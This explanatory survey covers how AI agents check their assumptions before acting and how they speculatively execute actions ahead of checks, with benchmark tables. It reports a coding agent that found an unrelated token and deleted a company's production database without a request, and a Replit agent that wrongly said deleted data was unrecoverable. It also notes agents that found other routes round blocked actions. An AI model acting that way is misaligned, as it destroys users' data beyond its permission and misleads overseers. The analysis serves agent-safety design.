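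They compared AMV-Guard with two simple policies, always acting and checking everything, and with adapted versions of Calibrate-Then-Act and EnvProbe. Song and Cai (2026) designed EnvProbe, in *Ask the World Before Acting*, to keep an agent's picture of its surroundings up to date. EnvProbe scores each belief by adding up its importance to the task, its relevance to the next action, its age and the agent's uncertainty about it, then checks the highest-scoring belief if its score is above a threshold. The comparison also included a static version of AMV-Guard, which uses the same estimates but chooses its checks at the start and doesn't revise the choice as results come in.

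| Method | Safe actions approved | Cases with a harmful action approved | Average checking cost | Tasks completed | Harm from any cause | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act always | 100% | 66.7% | 0 | 68.2% | 68.8% | 100% |
| Check everything | 100% | 23.7% | 1.98 | 74.6% | 28.0% | 62.7% |
| EnvProbe | 100% | 49.0% | 2.02 | 74.5% | 52.2% | 87.0% |
| Calibrate-Then-Act | 99.8% | 63.6% | 0.12 | 67.7% | 65.9% | 96.9% |
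| Static version | 100% | 0% | 1.84 | 72.3% | 6.8% | 38.8% |
| AMV-Guard | 100% | 0% | 1.22 | 73.9% | 7.0% | 44.2% |

AMV-Guard's coverage, the share of cases in which an approved action went ahead, was 44%. Only a third of the actions the agent first proposed were safe. AMV-Guard approved all of these, and some of the replacements the agent proposed after learning that a premise was false. In another 32% of cases the agent finished after this feedback without needing an approved action, and in the remaining 24% AMV-Guard declined.

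The static version also approved no harmful actions, so AMV-Guard's advantages over it are a 33.9% lower checking cost and slightly higher coverage. AMV-Guard did exactly as well as a planner that worked out the best possible sequence of checks from the same estimates. On a harder set of 2,000 cases, with more premises and a wider variety of checks, a version that looked only one step ahead had a 57% higher checking cost than that planner.

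The comparison with the other methods is less informative. The policy that checked everything still approved harmful actions in nearly a quarter of cases, because it didn't assess whether the results showed the action was safe enough. Calibrate-Then-Act made hardly any checks, but it was designed for tasks in which mistakes do no harm. These results are clearer evidence that agents need to make good decisions after a check than that AMV-Guard chooses better checks.

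The measured failure rate was zero, but the true rate may be higher. About 400 of the 600 proposals counted in this measure were unsafe, and a test of that size could easily miss a true failure rate of half a percent. The measure also excludes cases in which the agent proposed the wrong action from the start, which checking its memory could not fix. These errors account for most of the 7% of cases in which harm still occurred.

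With two other language models, AMV-Guard again approved no harmful actions and spent 42% and 59% less on checks than the static version. The 59% saving was with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, but with that model the agent completed only 70.2% of its tasks under AMV-Guard, compared with 74.8% under the static version and 77.2% with no gate.

In a separate test of the central idea, Wang and colleagues kept the action and the memory fixed and changed only the loss. AMV-Guard checked 0% of cases when the loss was low, 16% when it was medium and 63% when it was high. At the high level it approved no harmful actions, while a version that ignored the size of the loss approved them in 64% of cases. At the medium level, however, AMV-Guard also approved harmful actions in 64% of cases. A loss slightly too small to trigger a check can still be large enough to count as harm.

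### What it costs to check everything

Checking everything did not harm the agent's work on the simulated phone, but the result was very different in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps where the tasks are longer. Wang and colleagues ran 100 tasks twice, once with accurate notes and once with outdated ones.

| Method | Safe actions approved | Cases with a harmful action approved | Average checking cost | Tasks completed | Coverage |
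|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act always | 100% | 18.9% | 0 | 35.5% | 100% |
| Check everything | 54.7% | 6.3% | 5.60 | 11.0% | 37.4% |
| EnvProbe | 91.6% | 17.4% | 2.98 | 23.0% | 90.5% |
| Calibrate-Then-Act | 67.4% | 13.2% | 3.39 | 18.5% | 61.1% |
| Static version | 72.6% | 8.4% | 2.66 | 30.5% | 59.5% |
| AMV-Guard | 70.5% | 7.9% | 2.09 | 28.0% | 57.4% |

Checking everything cut the share of completed tasks from 35.5% to 11.0%, a drop far too large to be due to chance. This is probably because the agent had a limited budget for checks in each task. Once that ran out, the agent declined any action whose premises it hadn't confirmed, and declining even one necessary action kept it from finishing the task.

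Song and Cai found a similar conflict in their experiments, where each check took up a turn that the agent could have spent on the task. On tasks with a chain of dependent tools, they stopped counting the agent's uncertainty in EnvProbe's score. The agent's beliefs became more accurate, from 43% correct to 49%, but it had fewer turns left to act and completed only 8.2% of its tasks instead of 20.5%.

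AMV-Guard was a better compromise than checking everything. It approved harmful actions in 7.9% of cases, compared with 6.3% when everything was checked, but completed more than twice as many tasks. Compared with no gate, it cut harmful cases by more than half and lowered the task completion rate by 7.5 percentage points. Whether that is a good trade depends on how bad the harm is. AMV-Guard and the static version differed in harm and completed tasks by well within the margin of error, so its clearest benefit is again that it used fewer resources on checks.

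The AppWorld experiment covered only part of the design. The researchers treated each action as having one combined premise and one combined check, so AMV-Guard did not have to find the premises or choose between checks. The 7.9% therefore comes from an easier version of the problem than a real assistant would face.

### Premises it never finds and losses it has to be told

AMV-Guard can only check the premises on its list. If neither the language model nor the rules propose a premise, the later steps can't recover it, and AMV-Guard may approve the action with confidence. On familiar kinds of task it found every critical premise. Wang and colleagues then tried it on tasks for which its rules were less suitable:

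| Type of task | Critical premises found | Cases with a harmful action approved |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 100% | 0% |
| New family of tools | 95.9% | 8.2% |
| Requests in unstructured language | 95.0% | 10.1% |
| New subject area | 92.5% | 15.2% |

Missing one premise in thirteen let a harmful action through in about one case in seven. So whether the assistant avoids harmful approvals, as it did on the simulated phone, depends heavily on the tools being familiar. A fixed rule that holds every deletion for a person's approval doesn't have this weakness, but it also delays deletions that are plainly safe.

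AMV-Guard also needs θ. On the simulated phone, Wang and colleagues estimated the main losses from training cases, because the simulator recorded what went wrong and how badly. An assistant in a real office usually has no such record, so somebody must write the losses down. Both simulators also leave out damage to reputation, delayed harm and effects on people outside the task. An agent that used only the losses the simulators measure would tend to set θ too low.

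A mistake in θ is hard to notice because the program will run normally and make fewer checks. Suppose a wrong delivery in the address example would cost 20, but the designer counts only the price of the parcel and enters 1.5. The assistant will then send the parcel without checking the address, at an expected cost of 4. Checking first would have reduced that to 0.71.

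## A coding agent deletes a company's database on a guess

On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car rental businesses. The agent was part of the code editor Cursor and ran on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and it relied on an assumption it hadn't checked.

### One request and nine seconds

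Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the company's founder, Jer Crane, posted on X the next day. He wrote that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it found login details that didn't match. It tried to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, a storage disk that PocketOS rented from the cloud company Railway.

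To do this, the agent needed a token, a string of characters that programs use as a password. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token for managing web addresses, but it worked for everything in the company's Railway account. The agent then sent Railway one request containing the token, a delete command and the volume's ID. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

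The volume held both the production database, which customers were using, and its backups. The newest copy Crane could find elsewhere was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild those records from payments, calendars and emails.

### Where the accounts differ

Railway confirmed the main facts. Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote for the company in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent had found a token on the user's machine and that Railway's API had deleted the volume immediately, with no way to undo it.

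Reports differ on what task the agent was doing. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) described a routine "infrastructure optimisation" in which the agent misread an instruction to "clean up unused resources". If so, the agent overreacted to a real request. But Crane's post contains no such instruction, and Abdelwahab wrote that the agent was trying to fix something unrelated. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page also describes a staging task, so Crane's version is better supported.

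Crane wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited to one environment or one kind of operation. Abdelwahab replied that a customer could limit a token to a single project and environment, but conceded that Railway's set-up page didn't make this option obvious. A staging-only token would have stopped this request. But apart from a separate system for outside apps, the limits Abdelwahab listed only restrict where a token works, so Crane's complaint about operations seems fair.

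Early reports also overstated the final loss. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, reported that PocketOS had permanently lost its most recent months of data. But by Sunday, Crane had announced that Railway had recovered the data. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, reported for ABC News that both companies said the restoration took 30 minutes. Those 30 minutes began when Railway's chief executive and Crane got in touch directly, more than 30 hours after the deletion.

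Abdelwahab wrote that the customer had "all their data" back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) described the recovery as apparently complete. No outsider seems to have compared the restored database with the original. Railway keeps separate off-site copies in case a data centre fails. Abdelwahab said the deletion had made the ordinary backups "look unavailable", but he didn't specify which copy Railway had used. PocketOS lost two days of normal business but, as far as anyone has reported, no data. However, when the agent sent its request, neither it nor Crane had any reason to count on recovering the data.

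### An explanation written afterwards

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and added, "I didn't verify." Several news reports treated this as a confession.

The model generated the reply after the deletion, in answer to a question that implied it had done something wrong. The reply isn't a record of the computation that led to the deletion, and Futurism cautioned that Crane's account relies heavily on this self-diagnosis. Both companies agree that nobody requested a deletion, which supports part of the reply. But only the reply itself supports the claim that the agent assumed the deletion would affect only staging, and the agent may have made no assumption about this at all.

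An earlier accident shows how unreliable such replies can be. In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a database belonging to a user, Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent told him that rolling back to an earlier version couldn't restore the data, but he then recovered it himself. If he had believed the agent, he might have given up on data that still existed.

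The PocketOS agent also quoted a rule from its instructions that prohibited destructive "git commands" unless the user had asked for them. Git is a program that tracks changes to code. The agent deleted the volume with a web request, so the rule as quoted didn't strictly cover the deletion. A person would probably see that the rule's purpose applied to databases too, but a program that looked for the forbidden git commands would have allowed the request.

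### What a check would have cost

The agent could have checked several things before it sent the request. The costs here are rough estimates.

| Check | Likely cost | What it would have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| Look up which environment uses the volume | A few seconds and a few cents of computing | The volume held the live database |
| Read Railway's description of the delete command | Less than a minute | The deletion would be permanent |
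| Read Railway's page on backups | Less than a minute | The backups would go too |
| Ask Crane | A minute of his time, and a wait of minutes or hours | Nobody wanted to delete a volume |

The agent could very probably have done the lookup, because the token gave access to the whole account. The second check would have been reliable. *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's support forum, is about another customer's volume that was deleted on 13 April. A Railway employee told that customer that the API deleted volumes immediately and permanently, and quoted the documentation that said so.

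Suppose that asking Crane would have cost $50, including the delay, and that deleting the live database did $20,000 of harm. Asking was then worthwhile if the chance of deleting the wrong thing was above 50/20,000, or one in 400. If the harm were only $1,000, the threshold would be one in 20. With $20,000 of harm, a ten-cent lookup that gave the right answer would have been worthwhile at any chance above one in 200,000. Waiting would have done little harm, because the task was on a test system and Crane mentions no deadline.

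The rule for stored addresses would also have favoured checking here across a wide range of estimates, but only if the agent had considered that the volume might belong to the live system.

### The agent's choice and Railway's interface

One explanation of the accident is that the agent chose badly. When it hit a minor problem in a test system, it could have reported the mismatch and stopped. Instead it searched for a token that no one had given it for this purpose and used it to delete the database. Abdelwahab argued that a person running a command knows why they are running it, while an agent works from an interpretation of its task that can drift.

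The other explanation is that Railway's interface let a bad choice do too much damage. A person who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but the same command sent by a program through the API took effect immediately. Crane put most of the blame on this design. He argued that instructions to a model are only advice, and that the limits have to be built into the systems that carry out its requests.

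Both explanations are right in the sense that changing either the agent's choice or the interface would have prevented most of the harm. The missing grace period wouldn't have mattered if the agent had looked up the volume, and with a 48-hour grace period in the API, the agent's mistake would probably have caused only a short outage.

Abdelwahab explained that Railway's API ran commands as soon as they arrived because automated scripts had always relied on it to do so. A compulsory confirmation would have broken some scripts, since a script can't answer a pop-up question. Railway instead gave the API the same 48-hour delay as the website, so scripts keep working and users can undo a deletion during the delay.

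Fixing the interface seems more dependable than fixing the agent, because it protects against mistakes by any model or tired engineer. But Railway can change only its own service, and an agent with a powerful token for another service could make the same mistake there.

Crane also wanted Railway to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. Asking the agent to type DELETE would have added almost nothing, because an agent that had already chosen to delete the volume would have typed it. Railway could instead have asked the agent to name the volume's environment. If the agent believed that the volume belonged to staging, it would have typed "staging", and Railway could have rejected the request because the answer didn't match.

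### Catching commands that cannot work

Some checks take so little time and compute that an agent can run them before every action. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested a program that inspects shell commands, the typed instructions an agent uses to run other programs. It checks whether the command is grammatical, whether the program it names is installed, and whether that program's help text shows that it accepts the options in the command.

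The test used 9,930 commands for 482 programs. The 1,986 valid ones came from a public collection of examples. Althoubi made the other 7,944 by introducing errors, with equal numbers of missing programs, grammatical mistakes, invalid long options and invalid short options.

| Checks used | Invalid commands caught | Valid commands rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Program exists | 25.5% | 0% |
| Grammar and program exists | 50.0% | 0% |
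| All three | 95.8% | 10.0% |
| All three, skipping ambiguous options | 95.8% | 7.0% |

Once the checker had read the help text, inspecting a command took about 2.6 milliseconds. Every false alarm came from a real option that the checker had failed to find in that text. In the last row, the checker skips options with one dash and several letters, which are hard to interpret. This removed three points of false alarms without missing any more errors, but only because none of the errors Althoubi introduced involved such options, and real mistakes might.

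Four fifths of the test commands were invalid, but an agent's commands are mostly valid. Althoubi also tried 42 commands written by a Claude model, and all were valid. If 10 of every 1,000 commands were invalid, the full checker would catch nine or ten of them but also reject 99 valid ones, so only about one rejection in eleven would be correct. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only for bad grammar or a missing program, and only warning about a doubtful option.

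The errors that the checker catches perfectly are the least dangerous. If an agent names a program that doesn't exist, the computer returns an error message and does nothing else. The check is more useful for a long script, because the earlier lines would run before the computer reached the bad one.

### Edits that land in the wrong place

File edits are more dangerous because a misplaced edit can appear to succeed. Althoubi calls this a silent failure, as opposed to a clean failure, in which the edit isn't applied and the failure is visible to the agent.

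The test used 640 edits to 224 files of Python code. Althoubi determined the correct result of each edit in advance, then changed the file slightly, as might happen between an agent reading a file and editing it. When the agent used line numbers to say where to edit, moving the text by one line corrupted 99.1% of files. When it named the function to replace, the edit went to a different function with the same name in 12.7% of cases, even though the file hadn't changed.

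Edits that quoted the old text exactly never went to the wrong place, because an edit fails when its quotation no longer matches. But they succeeded in only 17.6% of the altered files. Accepting an approximate match raised the success rate to 97.7%, and the other 2.3% were silent failures. For edits with several parts, silent failures rose to 39%, because each part quoted less text.

Althoubi's program rejects an approximate match unless it is at least 90% similar to the quoted text and clearly better than the second-best match. The program made one silent error in 8,320 trials. But for single edits to altered files, it succeeded only 51% of the time, compared with 98% for the permissive method.

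For every 100 such edits, refusing gives up about 47 that would have worked and prevents about two that would have corrupted a file. Refusing is worthwhile if a corrupted file does more than about 20 times as much harm as a refused edit. It often will, because the agent can reread the file and try again after a refusal, while a corrupted file may go unnoticed for weeks. If good tests would catch the corruption within minutes, the permissive method may be better.

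### A valid command aimed at the wrong target

None of Althoubi's command checks would have stopped the PocketOS deletion. The agent used curl, a common program for sending web requests, with correct syntax and real options. The volume's ID was what Althoubi calls an "opaque handle", an identifier that contains no information about what it refers to. Althoubi acknowledges that the checks can't test opaque handles or catch a valid command that has a harmful effect.

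The file-editing results suggest that a delete request should have to include the environment and the name of the database as well as an ID. An ID is like a line number, because it points to a place without describing what should be there. With the added description, the request would work more like a quotation, and would fail if the description was wrong. This wouldn't help if the agent copied the description from Railway without considering it, or if it meant to delete the live database.

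A checker can catch that kind of mistake only if it considers what the user wanted. *Think Before You Act* (2026) introduces JevAct, which tries to do this for customer-service agents. Before the agent starts, a language model turns the company's policy into yes-or-no questions and code. When the agent proposes to change a record, the code checks facts in the records, such as dates and prices. A second model, Kev, answers questions that depend on the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for a cancellation. Kev outputs only a probability for each answer, so each task costs less than a fifth of a cent.

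If JevAct finds a problem, it returns the proposal to the agent with an explanation. The researchers compared agents with and without JevAct on three sets of tasks, running each task three times. The table shows the average change in percentage points.

| Tasks | Models tested | Solved in all three runs | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone support | 8 | +16.9 | +16.0 |
| Airline bookings | 6 | +3.0 | +5.0 |
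| General tool use | 9 | +3.2 | +0.5 |

The large improvement in phone support is weak evidence about harmful actions. Agents there failed mainly by giving up too early, and JevAct reminded them of steps they hadn't tried. The improvement disappeared when a different model played the customer. The airline tasks are better evidence, because a mistake there means a wrong booking or cancellation. On those tasks, four models became more consistent and two became less consistent.

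The code may also matter more than the second model. In one run of the airline tasks, GPT-4.1 succeeded 50% of the time by itself, 68% with the code alone, 57% with Kev's questions alone and 72% with both. Returning every proposed change once, whether or not anything was wrong with it, left GPT-4.1 at 50%. For another model, gpt-oss-120b, returning every change or a random selection helped as much as the full system, so the improvement may have come only from having a second attempt.

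JevAct would have had a better chance than Althoubi's checker of stopping the PocketOS agent because it can check whether the user requested the action, but it might still have failed for three reasons. First, JevAct checks only tools that its designers have marked as changing records, and this agent sent a web request from a general-purpose program. Second, for general tool use, JevAct also accepts an action if an error message requires it, and the mismatched login details might have caused Kev to get this wrong. Third, after two rejections, JevAct lets the next proposal through unchecked, which keeps an agent from getting stuck but is a bad rule for permanent deletions.

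Its list of questions is also incomplete. In one sample, it failed to catch 42 of 101 incorrect changes to records, because the questions were based on the company's policy and not on what the customer wanted.

### Agents that do not stop by themselves

A check is useful only if the agent can stop when the result is bad. Afoud and Wu (2026) studied this in *VReAct* with a small language model that had to answer questions by looking up several facts in turn. Without checks, the agent answered none of ten questions. It kept searching until it reached a 12-step limit or, when the researchers removed that limit, until the company running the model cut it off.

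With simple rules, such as rejecting an empty answer or a place name in reply to a "who" question, it answered eight of the ten and declined the other two. Across all the versions with checks, fixed rules led to eight of the nine corrections, and a language model used as a judge led to one. The rules required no extra model calls.

This was a pilot with 47 runs and only five different questions. The second round repeated the first exactly, so "eight of ten" means four of five. The improved agent also had a feature that kept it from repeating a search, and Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this alone might explain why it stopped.

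The pilot also includes an error much like the choice of the wrong volume. One question required the agent to identify a navigator, and it found the wrong man. His name passed every rule because it was a person's name and appeared in a document the agent had retrieved. The next step used it as if it were correct. Like Althoubi's checker, the rules tested the form of an answer but not whether it referred to the right thing.

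An agent must also stop before it takes a permanent step. In the AgentAbstain tests, some agents cancelled a flight before looking for a new seat. After deleting the database, the PocketOS agent wrote that it should have asked first. An agent that can explain its mistake afterwards may have already known enough to avoid it, so it makes sense to require agents to ask the relevant questions before any permanent step.

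### Checks before, during and after an action

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and sorts checks by whether they come before, during or after an action. For a deletion, the lookup is the check that comes before. During the deletion, a program at Railway could hold the request while it asks the owner. Afterwards, a test could check that the live system still works, but this is useful only if someone can still restore the data. Althoubi adds that automatic restoration depends on someone or something noticing an error, and a silent failure produces no error to notice.

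Checks during an action have the most supporting evidence. In one study of household agents, they reduced unsafe actions by 65%. But blocking single actions may not make a whole task safe. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of customer-service agents in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one unsafe action, the agents often found another. Dantas and colleagues call this the "verifier tax" and warn that the evidence for it comes from a single study.

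The PocketOS agent also found its own way to delete the volume, by searching unrelated files for a token. A check inside Cursor might have blocked the delete command in one form and missed it in another. Railway was better placed to stop the deletion because any request to delete the volume had to go through its systems.

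## Agents that act ahead of the check and undo wrong guesses

Railway's 48-hour delay lets a customer undo a deletion after the command has gone through. Being able to undo work can also save time. An agent can act on a guess while a slower check runs, then keep the work if the guess was right and discard it if not. Computer engineers call this speculative execution. Processors have long used it to start on instructions that the program may not need.

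In *Speculative Actions* (2025), Ye, Ahuja and colleagues applied the idea to AI agents, which spend much of their time waiting. They estimate that a chess game between two leading models takes about an hour, largely because each player starts thinking only after the other has moved.

### How the guessing works

Ye and colleagues treat everything an agent waits for as a call, whether it goes to a language model, a database, a website or a person. The source of the real answer is the actor. They pair it with a fast, inexpensive model that guesses what the answer will be. An online shop's agent, for instance, may have to look up a customer's order and then check the return rules for an item in it:

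1. The agent asks the database, which is the actor here, for the order.
2. Meanwhile, the guesser predicts the answer, perhaps that the order contains one jacket. It can make several guesses.
3. For each guess, the agent works out which call would come next and starts it immediately. Here it looks up the return rules for jackets.
4. The database returns the real order.
5. If the real order leads to a call that is already running, the agent keeps that call and drops the others. If no guess was right, it makes the correct call as it would have done anyway.

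Ye and colleagues call this method lossless because the agent should end up where it would have been if it had taken every step in order. The check only tests whether a guess matches the actor's answer, not whether that answer is good. If a slow model was going to delete PocketOS's database, an agent speculating this way would also delete it, possibly sooner.

### How much time it can save

Let p be the chance that at least one guess is right, and let α and β be the speeds of the guesser and the actor, so that a guess takes 1/α on average and a real call 1/β. Ye and colleagues' formula for the share of time saved over a long task is

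p/(1 + p) × α/(α + β).

The first factor is h, the share of steps that the agent starts early. It is smaller than p because the agent makes no new guesses during a step it started early. It can guess only during the other 1 − h of steps, so h = p(1 − h), which gives h = p/(1 + p). Even if every guess is right, only every second step starts early.

The second factor is the time saved by each right guess, as a share of one real call. A guess saves time only if it arrives before the real answer. Ye and colleagues assume that waiting times are exponentially distributed, so the chance that the guess arrives first is α/(α + β), and the expected remaining wait for the real answer is always the average length of a full call, however long the agent has already waited.

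A perfect, instant guesser would therefore save 50%. With p = 0.55 and a guesser four times as fast as the actor, the saving is 0.355 × 0.8, or about 28%.

This is probably too optimistic, because the proof counts the second step as finished when the early call returns, even though the agent can't use that result until the actor has confirmed the guess. With exponential waiting times, the early call often returns before the actor finishes, and including the extra wait halves the saving to about 14%. If every real call takes the same time, the actor always finishes before the early call returns, so there is no extra wait and the saving is p/(1 + p) × (1 − b/a), where b is the time for a guess and a is the time for a real call. That gives about 27% in the example, and the ceiling is still 50%.

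### Chess, shopping and web searches

Ye and colleagues' most direct measurement of the time saved came from chess games between two players, both GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. While one player was thinking, GPT-5 with low reasoning effort predicted its move, and the other player began analysing a reply to each prediction. With three predictions per turn, one matched the real move 54.7% of the time. Across five runs of 30 steps, the games took 19.5% less time on average, which is between the two corrected estimates. The saving varied a lot, partly because a correct prediction saves little time when the reply is easy to find.

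For shopping and web searches, the paper reports only how often the guesser predicted the next call, so the headline gain of "up to 20%" is based on chess alone. In the simulated shop, the guesser predicted the customer's next message and the calls it would require. It got 22% to 38% of the calls right, depending on the model. The cheaper models took two or three seconds to guess, while a customer needs about 30 seconds to type a message, so a right guess would usually be ready in time. But seven of the shop's 15 functions change records, and an agent can't safely start those on a guess unless it can hold back their effects.

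In the web-search test, an agent answered questions by looking up several Wikipedia pages in turn. With three guesses, it correctly predicted the next call up to 46% of the time. Only exact matches counted, so a search with the same meaning but different wording counted as a miss. Stronger models often scored lower because they varied the wording of their searches more.

### What extra guesses cost

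Each extra guess raises p by less than the one before, because it helps only if all the earlier guesses are wrong. If each guess is independently right 30% of the time, one guess gives p = 0.30, two give 0.51 and three give 0.66. But every guess uses tokens, whether or not it is right. By Ye and colleagues' cost formula, an agent that makes three different guesses per step uses about 2.65 times as many tokens as one that doesn't guess, if p = 0.55 and the guesser is four times as fast as the actor.

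The best policy is to add guesses in order of confidence, and to stop when the next one would raise the chance that one is right by too little to justify the extra computation. This applies the value of computation to guesses. In chess, a simple version that kept only guesses with a better than even chance of being right saved more time and used fewer extra tokens than always making one guess or always making two.

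A better guesser also helps, as long as it stays fast. In *LEAP*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a very small model on past decisions of the large model it had to predict. Training raised its agreement with one of the large models from 2–25% to 64–75%, depending on the task. Agents that used the small guesser ran 1.10 to 1.63 times as fast. The method reduces the time spent waiting for the large model but not for tools, so slow tools shrink the gain. Adding five seconds to every tool call cut the speed-up from 1.58 to 1.20 on one set of tasks and from 1.20 to 1.02 on another.

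### Letting the guess take effect immediately

Ye and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which guesses took effect before the actor had evaluated them. The agent adjusted a Linux setting for the minimum time a program runs before another can use the processor. A slow model chose a value every 10 to 15 seconds, and a fast model changed it every second in between. Each new choice by the slow model replaced the fast model's latest value.

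Together, the models found the best setting in about 13 seconds. The slow model alone took about 200 seconds, and the fast model alone settled on a worse setting after 20. In another test, the researchers deliberately chose a bad setting. Over the next 20 seconds, the 95th-percentile delay averaged 37.9 milliseconds with both models and 54.0 milliseconds with only the slow model's decisions.

Acting without waiting makes sense here because waiting would leave a bad setting in place, and the slow model corrects a wrong guess within seconds. But changing the setting doesn't recover the time that programs lost under the old one. This experiment used an artificial workload, so a few slow seconds harmed nobody.

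Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Latency of LLM Search Agent via Speculation-based Algorithm-System Co-Design*, went further by leaving out the check for some steps. They compared the searches a model chose without reasoning to those it chose after reasoning. The two matched 73.4% of the time at the first step, about 40% overall and as little as 11% in later steps. Their agent skips the reasoning at first, rates its own guesses from 1 to 5, and returns to full reasoning once every rating falls below a threshold. It ran up to 1.65 times as fast and answered about as accurately. About a quarter of first searches didn't match, which would be too many for payments but is tolerable here because a poor search wastes only a moment and may still turn up something useful.

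### Which actions qualify

Fareed (2026), in *Cost-Aware Speculative Execution for LLM-Agent Workflows*, proposes a test that an action must pass before an agent may start it on a guess. It has to meet at least one of three conditions:

- **The action has no side effects.** Looking up a price leaves nothing to undo.
- **Repeating the action correctly leaves the same final state as if the wrong attempt had never happened.** For example, an agent may enter the wrong delivery date for an order and then write the right date over it.
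- **The agent holds back the effects until it has confirmed the guess.** It can save an email as a draft, for instance.

The assistant with the $2,000 invoice could meet the third condition by filling in the transfer during the phone call to the supplier and releasing the money only if the supplier confirmed the account number. Sending the money during the call would meet none of the three conditions.

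If an action passes, Fareed compares the value of the time saved, L, with the price of the call, C. With a probability P that the guess is right, the expected gain is

P × L − (1 − P) × C.

In one of Fareed's examples, a wrong guess wastes a call that costs 1.65 cents, and a right guess saves five seconds, with each second valued at one cent. The guess is worth making if it is more than about 25% likely to be right. A cost-conscious operator can require the expected gain to be at least the price of the call, which raises the threshold to about 50%.

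The formula contains no term for harm, so Fareed forbids guessing at any action that fails the test, however likely the guess is to be right. Including harm in the calculation would nearly always lead to the same answer as the ban, because speculation usually saves only seconds. Here, a 90% chance of being right gives an expected gain of about 4.3 cents, which a 10% chance of doing more than 43 cents of harm would outweigh. The ban also doesn't require anyone to estimate the harm. Fareed checked the rule only on synthetic numbers, which don't show how many actions in real work would pass the test.

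The second condition is easy to confuse with idempotence. An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, and Ye and colleagues list such actions among the safe ones. *SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that deleting a file is idempotent, yet a wrongly guessed deletion is still a loss. Fareed's condition, applied strictly, excludes this case because deleting the right file afterwards doesn't bring back the wrong one. Even overwriting a wrong value can come too late. If a warehouse reads the wrong delivery date before the agent corrects it, the parcel may already be on a van.

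Song and colleagues' system reuses a customer's past calls as guesses, and gives each tool a label that determines whether the agent may run it early. They found that confidence in a guess cannot replace the label, because an outdated call can resemble the new request as closely as a correct one does. But the label is only reliable if somebody describes the tool correctly, and one label per tool is sometimes too coarse. For example, the web-request program that the PocketOS agent used can read a page or delete a volume. Song and colleagues accept that some tools need a decision for each call.

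### Running guesses in isolated copies

A coding agent changes files constantly, so many of its actions have side effects. *AOSPEC* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent guess at these actions by running each guess in an isolated copy of its files. If the guess is right, the copy becomes the real version. Otherwise the system deletes the copy.

Even when the system guesses the right action, its result can be out of date if the files have changed. Suppose the agent will probably run its tests soon, so the system starts them early in a copy of the files. Meanwhile the agent fixes a bug. When it asks for the tests, the early results are for the old code. AOSpec therefore records which version of the files each copy started from, and accepts a result only if the agent asks for the same action and the files still match that version.

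This second comparison also lets AOSpec guess an action several steps ahead without predicting the steps in between, as long as those steps don't change the files. Chen and colleagues found that predictions were right 20.9% of the time for one step, but only 2.4% for three steps in a row and 1.2% for five. Concentrating on slow commands also makes sense, since the 17% of calls that lasted a second or more took up 97% of the time spent on tools.

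AOSpec also guesses the output of commands that are still running. In replays of recorded coding tasks, it cut total time by 11.8% when the agent's model took 20 milliseconds per token, and by 32.5% when the model took 1 millisecond. The original Speculative Actions method saved almost nothing in most of these settings, because it could overlap a long command only with the model's much shorter turn. The replays kept the agent's actions fixed, so they did not test whether a live agent would take the same actions.

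*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a more selective comparison. It tracks which files each command reads and checks only those for changes. Before it accepts an early result, it also checks that the action matches the one the agent has now chosen, that the output has the proper form and that the changes can still be applied. It blocks network messages from the copies and runs irreversible actions in their normal order. Agents ran 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast on three sets of coding tasks. The system accepted no wrong results in 4,010 audited cases, though an error rate as high as one in 1,300 could produce the same record.

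Isolation works only for things the system can copy. AOSpec's version number covers only files, so Chen and colleagues exclude commands that depend on or change anything else. A command that emails a customer still sends the email when it runs in a copy, unless something blocks the message.

### What undoing cannot restore

Ye and colleagues acknowledge that speculation can do harm when an action deletes records or places orders. They would still allow it if the agent can repair a wrong guess afterwards, for instance with a refund. This kind of repair is called a compensating action because it offsets the earlier action without erasing it.

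A refund returns the price, but the customer may wait several days for the money, and the shop may already have paid for postage. Suppose a guessed order saves ten seconds, worth a cent each, and a wrong order costs $5 in postage and handling even after the refund. The guess then has to be right more than 98% of the time to break even. Messages are even harder to repair, because the recipient may have acted on the first one before the agent sends a correction.

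Restoring an agent from a saved state can also create new problems, because the agent may repeat actions it has no record of. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) gives an example in which a service creates a login credential for an agent, but the agent fails before recording it. After being restored from an earlier copy, the agent asks again and gets a second credential. The first still exists, but the agent can no longer track or cancel it. If the repeated request were a payment, the supplier might get the money twice. A bank can prevent this by ignoring the second request if the agent attaches the same reference number to both.

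The claim that guessing ahead is lossless is slightly too strong, even when an agent has no outside effects to undo. Xu and colleagues guarantee that the large model chose every action their agent takes, but not that the whole task runs as it would have without guessing. Running several requests at once slightly changes the arithmetic inside the model, which can change one decision and then everything after it. In 16 comparisons on tasks with tools, the number of successes rose in eight, fell in five and stayed the same in three, and never changed by more than three tasks. These differences look like chance variation rather than harm from guessing, but someone who needs exactly the same result each time can't rely on this method.

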